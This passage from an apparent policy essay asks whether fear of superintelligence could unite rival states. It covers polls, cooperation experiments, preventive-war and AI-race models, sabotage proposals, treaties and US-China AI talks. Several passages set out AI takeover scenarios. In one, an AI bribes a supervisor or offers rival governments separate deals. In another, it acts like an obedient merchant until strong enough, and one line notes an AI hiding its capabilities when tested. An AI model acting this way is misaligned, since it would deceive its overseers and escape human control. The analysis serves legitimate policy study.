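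Many people would find such evidence easy to believe. Nearly nine in ten American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43 per cent thought it very likely, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025). An attack by an AI acting on its own might at first look exactly like the attack they expect from a foreign government.

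### How afraid are people, and where?

Between 13 and 15 September 2026, just after prominent warnings from people in the AI industry, the polling firm Public First ran a survey for Politico on whether AI might destroy humanity. It polled more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain). IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, reports that between 55 and 65 per cent in each country thought either that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or that there was a "significant" or "moderate" risk of this. Between 22 and 33 per cent saw a very low risk or none. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

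The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American figures in more detail. Seventeen per cent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk, and 26 per cent saw a moderate one. The total is 63 per cent, but only 37 per cent without the moderate group. It is hard to know what people mean by a moderate risk that everyone will die. Somebody who took even a one-in-twenty chance of this seriously would presumably want the government to drop almost everything else.

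The survey also asked people whether AI development should pause, because AI is already good enough and a pause would reduce the risks, or continue towards more powerful systems for the sake of large benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain, and support for continuing from about 31 to 40 per cent. Digi24's Romanian report, *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, adds that majorities in several of the countries would accept falling behind others if this made AI development safer and more responsible.

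That last result is encouraging, because fear of falling behind makes a pause hard to agree on. Similarly, in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September, 73 per cent said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent that it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. But respondents did not have to give anything up to choose safety, and few people will say they are against it. When Public First asked about giving way to other countries, nearly half of Trump's 2024 voters said the United States should not do so, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. These voters also matter more to the president than the average respondent does.

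Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of American opinion on AI. All five found more negative views than positive ones, though the size of the gap depended on the wording. Many people choose a middle answer when pollsters offer one. In a Pew Research Center survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer.

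Opinion looks different in a wider set of countries. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). A Pew survey, also of 37 countries, found a mixture of concern and excitement, with pessimism about jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). These results are consistent with the six-country poll, because people can enjoy using a chatbot and still worry about where the technology is heading. But people's general feelings about AI are weak evidence of whether they would support a treaty to restrain it.

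All six countries in the Public First survey are NATO allies, so even a strong shared fear among them would not show whether rivals share it. The common-enemy argument requires rivals, such as Americans and Chinese or Indians and Pakistanis, to fear the same thing at the same time, and the survey did not include China, India or Pakistan.

### People who would not join

Between a fifth and a third of people in the six countries saw little or no risk. Some experts agree. Fearon, whose theory of war the common-enemy argument relies on, has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence if, by hypothesis, nobody can currently conceive of one. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a fair reply, but governments may do nothing about a threat they find hard to conceive of. Rendall and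 colleagues expect officials, who have no experience of a superintelligence, to dismiss the idea as science fiction.

Other people do not mind that machines may replace humans. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humankind's descendants in *Mind Children* (1988), and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. Rendall and colleagues cite two milder views. A philosopher argues that living under a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad, and a researcher suggests that such a system might adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational. Rendall and colleagues object that intelligence need not lead to any particular morality, and that a machine could understand what is right without acting on it.

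Few people hold such views, but an AI would not need many helpers. Gloor imagined it bribing one susceptible member of the team that supervised it. A technician with the right password might matter more than an army, so a few sympathisers could do more damage than they can in most wars.

### Offers to the weaker side

The case for unity is strongest if the AI would kill everyone, since then nobody could gain by helping it. *Keep the Coalition Large*, part of an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes this case and argues that everyone who opposes extinction should support a ban on superintelligence, whatever they think about drones or AI art. Like Hinton, it cites as a precedent the cooperation between Cold War rivals to prevent nuclear war.

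But unlike a nuclear warhead, an AI might offer one side a separate deal. Gloor described how it could send copies of its source code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments that had little to lose and much to gain. It would promise to help them dominate the world if they built a second version of it and gave that version access to all their strategic resources. This would be the kind of wedge strategy Qin's ministers used against the other Chinese kingdoms.

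A sensible government should distrust such an offer, because a superintelligence that had beaten everybody else would no longer need an ally. Here the commitment problem works in humankind's favour. But a desperate government might still accept. Suppose it gives itself a 30 per cent chance of surviving a war with its neighbours. The AI offers help that would make victory certain, but the government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the AI will destroy it afterwards. Accepting would still raise its chance of survival from 30 to 40 per cent. It would refuse only if its neighbours offered it something better, such as peace. Powerful states that wanted to keep an alliance together would therefore have to look after the governments most likely to leave it.

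Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, looked for historical precedents for a takeover in a 2020 post for the research group AI Impacts. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The Spaniards then broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the region. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the emperor, later killed him, and allied with some of the Inca generals. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand men, but by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean with the help of local allies.

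Kokotajlo concluded that an AI would not need godlike technology to take over the world. The conquerors had somewhat better weapons than their opponents, and he guessed that they also had more experience of this sort of diplomacy. They were not united, since Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the war is between ordinary humans and humans with AI advisers, rather than between humans and robots, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers.

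He said he was not a historian, and readers objected that European diseases explained much of the conquerors' success. He answered that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had seized and killed the emperor, that it also struck Cortés's allies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. The last point is weaker than it looks, because Afonso wanted ports and did not try to conquer the great empires of Asia, so the one case without an epidemic also involved the least conquest.

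Historians also object that the Spaniards were not really the main actors. Matthew Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the conquest as their own civil war, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo describes how the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades, fought Cortés when he arrived and only then allied with him, contributing tens of thousands of warriors. They expected to gain from the alliance because a victorious city in their world usually taxed the others and let them govern themselves. Spain intended to rule directly, though the Tlaxcaltecs did secure some self-government for the rest of the sixteenth century.

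Carballo rejects the old accusation that the Tlaxcaltecs were traitors for joining the Spanish against the Aztecs. The accusation would make sense only if the Tlaxcaltecs had thought of themselves and the Aztecs as one people, and they had no reason to. They saw the Aztecs as an old enemy and the Spanish as useful strangers. A government at war with its neighbour today might likewise see the neighbour as the enemy and an AI as useful.

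Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, doubts that superior weapons explain much of Europe's expansion before the Industrial Revolution. Europeans depended on local allies and, above all, deferred to powerful non-Western states. This counts against the idea that a slightly superior force can conquer the world, but it makes the wedge strategy more plausible. An AI that was not yet strong enough to fight everybody might behave for years like a polite foreign merchant, obeying its hosts and making itself useful.

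Unlike the Tlaxcaltecs, who had never dealt with Spaniards and could not have known what would follow, today's leaders can read about Cortés. Governments can also agree in advance to publish any offer an AI makes them, which would make secret deals riskier to accept.

### A threshold nobody can see

To prevent a superintelligence from taking over, states would have to stop before the point where people could no longer control their machines. Economists have tested how well people cooperate to stay on the safe side of such a threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten. The researchers had climate change in mind but did not tell the students.

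Each player could buy up to 20 chips for a common pot. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid 5 cents to each member of the group. In the simplest version, each player lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. The group could buy only 100 chips at the lower price, so it needed at least 50 at €1 to avoid the loss. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

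When players know the threshold, they have a financial reason to keep their word. If the other nine contribute 15 chips each, the tenth saves €6 by contributing nothing, but then the group misses the threshold and everyone loses €15.

In two other versions, a computerised wheel chose the threshold at random, somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, after everybody had paid. No single chip was decisive any more, but each one beyond the hundredth lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to its buyer. With the 5 cents that every chip paid, the buyer got back 20 cents on a €1 chip that was worth €2 to the group as a whole. The group therefore did best if everyone bought all 20 chips, but each player did better by leaving the €1 chips to others.

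Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether players knew the size of the loss. Ten groups played each version.

| What the players knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average proposal for the group | Average pledge per player | Average group contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 8 of 10 | 151.9 | 14.7 | 150.9 |
| Threshold 150, loss €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 149.1 | 14.4 | 155.5 |
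| Threshold 100 to 200, loss €15 | 0 of 10 | 166.3 | 15.8 | 77.2 |
| Threshold 100 to 200, loss €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 167.0 | 15.5 | 79.9 |

Players who did not know the threshold proposed more than the others but contributed about half as much. About three in ten of them contributed nothing, and more than a third contributed exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. Sixteen of their 20 groups contributed too little to have any chance of success. The other four had a chance of between 7 and 20 per cent, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

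Players also broke their pledges far more often when they did not know the threshold. When they knew it, 98 per cent contributed at least what they had pledged, and only two groups failed, each because one member contributed far less than promised. When they did not know it, 82 per cent in one version and 75 per cent in the other broke their pledges. Not knowing the size of the loss made no significant difference. Governments may therefore not need to agree on how bad a loss of control would be, as long as they know where the danger begins.

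Nobody knows where the danger threshold for AI lies, because no one has built a superintelligence and there is no past case to measure. The threshold depends on how capable the system is and how well people guard it, and both keep changing. Better training methods get more out of the same computing power, so a limit on chips that is safe today may not be safe in five years. Rendall and colleagues describe current measurements of AI capabilities as imprecise and frequently wrong, and a system that can recognise a test may hide what it can do. Researchers can't find the threshold by crossing it, because they might not be able to go back.

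*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, by Barrett and Dannenberg, reports a later experiment in which groups cooperated when uncertainty about the threshold was small and failed to when it was large. Better tests of AI systems could reduce uncertainty about where the danger begins, and so help to keep the peace as well as prevent accidents. Governments could also agree on a limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training a single system. Crossing an agreed limit brings no automatic penalty, so other states would have to punish any state that crossed it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest restricting trade with countries that stay out of an agreement, as the ozone treaty did.

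Governments would have a harder task than the students, who were not rivals and gained no power over one another by buying fewer chips. A state that keeps developing AI while others stop could gain a military lead. But the students stood to lose only about €15 each. If they had stood to lose more than €95, even an expensive chip would have been worth its price to the buyer, provided that the others had already brought the group to 100. Governments that believed they might lose everything would have a similar reason to hold back, even without knowing exactly where the threshold was. Those that saw only a moderate risk would be closer to the Magdeburg students' position.

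## Does the prospect of superintelligence make war between states more or less likely?

Until somebody builds a superintelligence, leaders can act only on forecasts. They have a reason to cooperate with rival states if they expect people to lose control of it, but a reason to attack a rival now if they expect that rival to build and control it first.

### Attacking a rival's project

A decisive advantage is the extreme case of the shift in power that leads to preventive war in Fearon's theory. A state whose AI could find every enemy submarine and shoot down every missile would be nearly certain to win a war, so its rivals could not rely on its earlier promises.

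*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this to the United States and China. Neither attacks the other, largely because each can retaliate with nuclear weapons. If a superintelligence could take that ability away, a rival would have good reason to see an American project to build one as a threat to its existence, and might strike American data centres and chip factories first. It could use hacking, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. Since neither side wants an all-out nuclear war, the attacker might convince itself that the fighting would stay limited.

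Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race to build superintelligence without a serious risk of war with China. China might not understand what a superintelligence could do, but then it would not be competing. The United States might keep its project secret, which is hard because the project needs enormous buildings and a lot of electricity. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety. They also point out that a rival that can steal American research may keep up without attacking. Good security at an AI company could therefore make an attack on its data centres more likely.

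A war could also start even if neither side had a decisive advantage. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so Rendall and colleagues expect governments to disagree about who is ahead, and two of them might go to war, each expecting to win. One side might not know that the other had already hacked its defences. Even a mistaken fear of losing its nuclear weapons in a first strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

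*Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how Washington could reassure its rivals, notes that estimates differ dramatically on how likely any of this is. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that fell behind would regularly end up fighting. But players in such a game know from its rules what the technology will do, whereas a real government's advisers would disagree about it.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash examined what makes states more or less inclined to preventive war and applied this to AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite the paper when they say it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that politicians may not take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it,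 and that an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and say a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

The record of attacks on nuclear programmes mostly supports the doubters. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. None of the three had a nuclear weapon. The United States considered attacking China's programme before China tested its first bomb in 1964, but decided against it. China and the United States now each have at least hundreds of warheads, so an attack on either would be far more dangerous than the attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran.

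Superintelligence might not give a country a decisive advantage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from Perry World House and RAND, Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, countries have much less reason to start a preventive war. But governments would have to decide whether to start one before anyone knew if he was right, so they would act on what they believed.

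In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses the RAND research and considers whether the AI race makes war more likely. His answer is "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". He sees a dilemma, because leaders cannot prepare for AI unless they understand how powerful it may become, but understanding this may lead them to start a war over it. The common-enemy argument faces the same dilemma. It requires governments to take superintelligence seriously, but a government that does so may fear the country building it more than the superintelligence itself.

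*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could reduce this fear by showing that it would not use a decisive advantage to dominate other countries. Its rivals would only need to be confident enough of this not to start a war. Even that is difficult because of the commitment problem. An American president can't bind the next one, and a promise to use overwhelming power gently is easiest to break once the power exists. Rivals would probably be more reassured if the United States limited the size of its advantage, which the paper treats as a separate policy.

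### Taiwan

Taiwan may be the most likely place for a war over AI, and China and the United States could fight there anyway. The island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Beijing claims it as part of China. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to add to existing tensions and make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

Taiwan's chip factories could make China either more or less likely to go to war. If China depends on chips from Taiwan, a war that wrecked the factories would hurt it badly. But since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China, which leaves China with less to lose. A Chinese government that thought it was about to lose the AI race might even see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to slow the United States down. The Trump administration has since allowed Nvidia to sell China some powerful chips, such as the H200,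 under conditions. Critics say this helps China catch up, but it also gives China a reason to want the factories to keep running.

The United States wants to make more of these chips at home. That would reduce the damage from a war over Taiwan, but it would also remove one American reason for defending the island. For now, AI is probably a minor motive for China, if Chinese officials really think that runaway progress is a long way off. Beijing has wanted Taiwan since 1949 for reasons that have nothing to do with chips.

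### Can the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack could prevent a race. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked.

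They think a state has two reasons to sabotage a rival's attempt at superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the machine, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. The first reason is a problem for the common-enemy argument, because a government that fears the machine and has no interest in dominating anybody might still attack a neighbour whose laboratory it considered careless.

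Hendrycks and colleagues describe steps a worried government could take against a rival's AI project. It would start by spying on the project. Next it could secretly corrupt the training data, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished system performed worse than its makers expected. If that did not work, it could openly attack the cooling equipment or a nearby power station with malicious software, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

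They doubt that a state could protect itself against all this. No existing defence can reliably stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and push the cost of the project to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. Each government should therefore expect its rivals to disable such a project before it was finished, which would give it little reason to begin.

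Iran's nuclear programme shows how the early steps, such as sabotage, can delay a project but still lead to military strikes. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts trace to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at the enrichment plant at Natanz. It delayed the programme without starting a war. But the threat of sabotage did not deter Iran, which rebuilt the centrifuges, and in 2025 American and Israeli aircraft bombed Natanz. Data centres have since become targets as well. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though it did so during an existing war and not to stop an AI project.

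*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by one of the plan's critics at RAND, argues that the threat is not credible. Neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets inside the other country without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to attack.

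The last objection seems the most serious to me of the three, because the nuclear comparison fails at exactly this point.

Unlike a missile launch, which is a single event that radar can detect, AI progress happens month by month. Even if an intelligence explosion has already begun, nobody has bombed a laboratory because of it. If governments cannot say what would trigger an attack, a rival can keep advancing in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

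Hendrycks and colleagues have partial answers. They want states to spell out in advance how they would respond to each step, to build large data centres far from cities, and to agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also want inspections that can distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. The proposals are sensible, but a standoff that depends on inspections and agreed limits is close to an arms control treaty.

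*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States become resilient enough to withstand whatever a rival's AI could do, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it. A government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack before it happens. The strategy works only if the AI doesn't give the rival a decisive advantage, but that may be the more likely case.

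### Is it rational to race?

A race to build superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma only if building it is the better choice for each state whatever its rival does, as *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. Many people see the race as such a dilemma and so assume that states will race whatever the danger. In the original thought experiment, which RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces to the institute's own work in the 1950s, two captured criminals must each decide whether to betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept silent.

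Katzke and Futerman instead see a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better whenever *q* is more than one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman say inspections would not have to be perfect.

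The conclusion depends on the payoffs, which they chose to illustrate the idea. If racing alone were worth 9.5 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. They also give an example in which racing is rational. In it, an American government believes that its own superintelligence would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as extinction. It therefore races, even though it knows that this endangers everybody.

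*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to work out when each kind of situation arises. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Winning the race safely is worth 1. Losing it safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1. In a catastrophe, each state loses *C*. The safety level *s* is the chance that the winner's machine stays under control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent if a racing state wins. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely.

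A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s*′(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*′)*C*],

where *s*′ is the rival's safety level. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ (sigma) is the technological uncertainty. A larger σ makes a lead count for less. Racing against a state that pauses has the same effect as an extra 0.15 of lead. Between two equal states, this raises the racer's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent if σ is 0.1, but only to 68 per cent if σ is 0.2.

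The following payoffs are arithmetic from the paper's formula, for two equal states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Both pause | State races alone | State pauses alone | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

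By the same arithmetic, if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as the prize is good, a race is the only stable outcome. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Preemption. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each state does best to copy the other, so it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. This is Trust, the situation that Katzke and Futerman describe. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does, which the paper calls Safe Harmony. If σ is 0.2, the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less likely to bring victory.

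The upper limit is so high because a state gains little safety by pausing while its rival races. Its chance of winning drops from 50 to 18 per cent, but the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15 to about 12 per cent, since the rival will probably win.

The fourth outcome, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and σ at 0.1, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states pause. If the loss from a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of the prize, the leader pauses but the weaker state takes the risk of racing, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

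Sharing the benefits would help. If the loser still received 30 per cent of what the winner got, the limits for two equal states would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Attitudes to defeat matter just as much. In the basic version, *C* measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing the race. A government that thought a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction would set *C* to zero and always race. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

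### What the model leaves out

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states see the same cost, which they list as a limitation of the model. Suppose one government puts it at 10 and the other at 1, with the other figures as in the table. The fearful government then pauses and its rival races, each regardless of what the other does. The fearful state wins only 18 per cent of the time and still faces a 12 per cent risk of catastrophe. Fear in one government is therefore not enough to make both pause, and it may help the rival.

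The states also choose only once. Real governments would watch each other for years and could resume work if the other side cheated, which might make a pause easier to keep. But Roussel and colleagues expect that a pause could break down later, once getting ahead of the rival brought greater benefits than further safety work.

A more basic problem is the model's definition of a pause. Even if both states pause, one of them still wins, so each can expect half the prize. This fits two countries developing superintelligence slowly and safely better than it fits a moratorium. Suppose instead that a state that pauses stops development and cannot win. If its rival races, pausing does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, because the rival will finish anyway. With the same 15 per cent risk, racing is then the better reply to a racing rival however high *C* is. Safe Harmony disappears, and even terrified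 governments would pause only if they trusted each other to do the same.

Neither state in the model can attack the other, so the model can explain when states would race but not when they would fight. A race need not end in war, but it creates the fears that lead to preventive attacks. The results suggest that fear of a catastrophe can remove the reason to race, provided both governments feel it strongly and each can check what the other is doing.

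Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm is rising, citing opinion polls, scientists' warnings and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. However, the governments that founded these institutes may still want to win.

RAND researchers have built similar models. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, includes the returns that states earn along the way and their beliefs about the costs and about how soon AGI will arrive. These additions make the choice more realistic, because better AI brings money and military power long before it becomes superintelligent. A state that pauses therefore loses something at once, while the catastrophe it avoids may seem distant. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds growing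 risks to all players, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. The answer depends mostly on how much governments really fear a catastrophe, which we can't learn from any of these models.

### Treaties to stop the race

If two governments would each pause as long as the other did, a treaty could help by letting each check on the other. A draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would put the United States and China at the head of a coalition. Its members would track advanced chips, limit the computing power used to train any AI system, and ban research that brought superintelligence closer.

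Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal too much. For example, an inspector who counts the missiles at a base also learns where to attack them. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later added that agreements are easiest when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not already in use throughout the economy and the armed forces.

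AI in general fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass them, because it would need exceptionally large data centres and nobody would be using the machine yet. Satellites could spot the buildings, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could help show what was happening inside. Hendrycks and colleagues describe chips that could detect which country they were in from the time signals took to reach them. They also hope AI inspectors could examine a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules.

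The distinction may be harder to draw than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Companies use very large data centres to train commercial systems, and a better commercial system may also be a step towards superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. Rendall and colleagues expect better methods to eventually let people build a superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspectors would then have to watch far more places, and governments would have many more chances to accuse each other of cheating.

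People also disagree about how to deal with a country that breaks the rules or never accepts them. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at the risk of war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. Katzke and Futerman think such enforcement would rarely be necessary, because a state that understood the danger would not want to build a superintelligence if it trusted others not to. But they assume that governments are rational and well informed, and a treaty would also have to work when some are not.

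Using force to enforce limits on AI could cause a war. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, claiming that it had weapons programmes that the United Nations had forbidden. Inspectors had found no such weapons, and American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in the 1990s. Software is easier to hide than a chemical weapons factory, so similar mistakes are likely with AI. Also in 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. No country invaded it, even after it tested a bomb in 2006.

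Even without a treaty, a frightened government might bomb a rival's data centre. A treaty that set limits and required regular inspections could prevent some attacks by showing that a suspicious building was harmless. But it might also oblige its members to act against a country they would otherwise have ignored. Whether it made war less likely overall would depend on how many false alarms the inspectors could settle, and on how often members felt they had to use force to keep their threats believable.

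Members could also punish a violator by restricting trade, as Barrett and Dannenberg suggest, instead of attacking it. This would suit AI well, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a country that could not buy them would find it hard to build a superintelligence. Restrictions would be least effective against the United States, whose companies design most of these chips, and China, which is learning to make its own.

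## Has the danger brought the United States and China together so far?

A treaty on superintelligence would achieve little without the United States and China, which lead the world in AI and which no other country could force to join. They are the obvious test of the common-enemy argument before superintelligence exists. Because they have not fought each other since the Korean War, the test can show whether the danger has eased their rivalry, but not whether it has stopped a war.

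### First steps, 2023 to 2025

On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration about the most advanced AI systems. The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not, and said that difficulty controlling these systems could be one cause. They promised to keep meeting and to support research, but set no limits on what anyone could build.

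Later that month President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California that their governments should discuss AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but published no joint text. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. On the day of the talks, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors. No second round of talks took place before he left office.

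In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the affirmation. The United States had already made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022, so Lima required no change from it. But China had not made the promise before, though American diplomats had been urging it to. Neither government can check what the other connects to its launch systems.

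Cooperation then weakened. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China and dozens of other countries signed a statement on AI, but the new Trump administration refused to. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that the AI future would not be won by hand-wringing about safety. By April the two countries had imposed tariffs of more than 100 per cent on each other's goods.

### The summits of 2026

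After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's government announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI, but the White House did not confirm it, CBS News reported. Xi then spoke about the danger more directly than Trump had. In June he warned of a "loss of control", and in July he said that countries must work together to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

The talks began in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that they were part of a round of trade negotiations, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade negotiations, also chaired the AI talks, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

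The presidents ended their summit on 25 September without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). By the next morning, the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments had also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

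The two governments describe the dialogue differently. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Chinese officials still call it a dialogue on AI. When a journalist asked whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the governments are negotiating about machines far beyond human ability.

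Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to set up the alert channel in the next round and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

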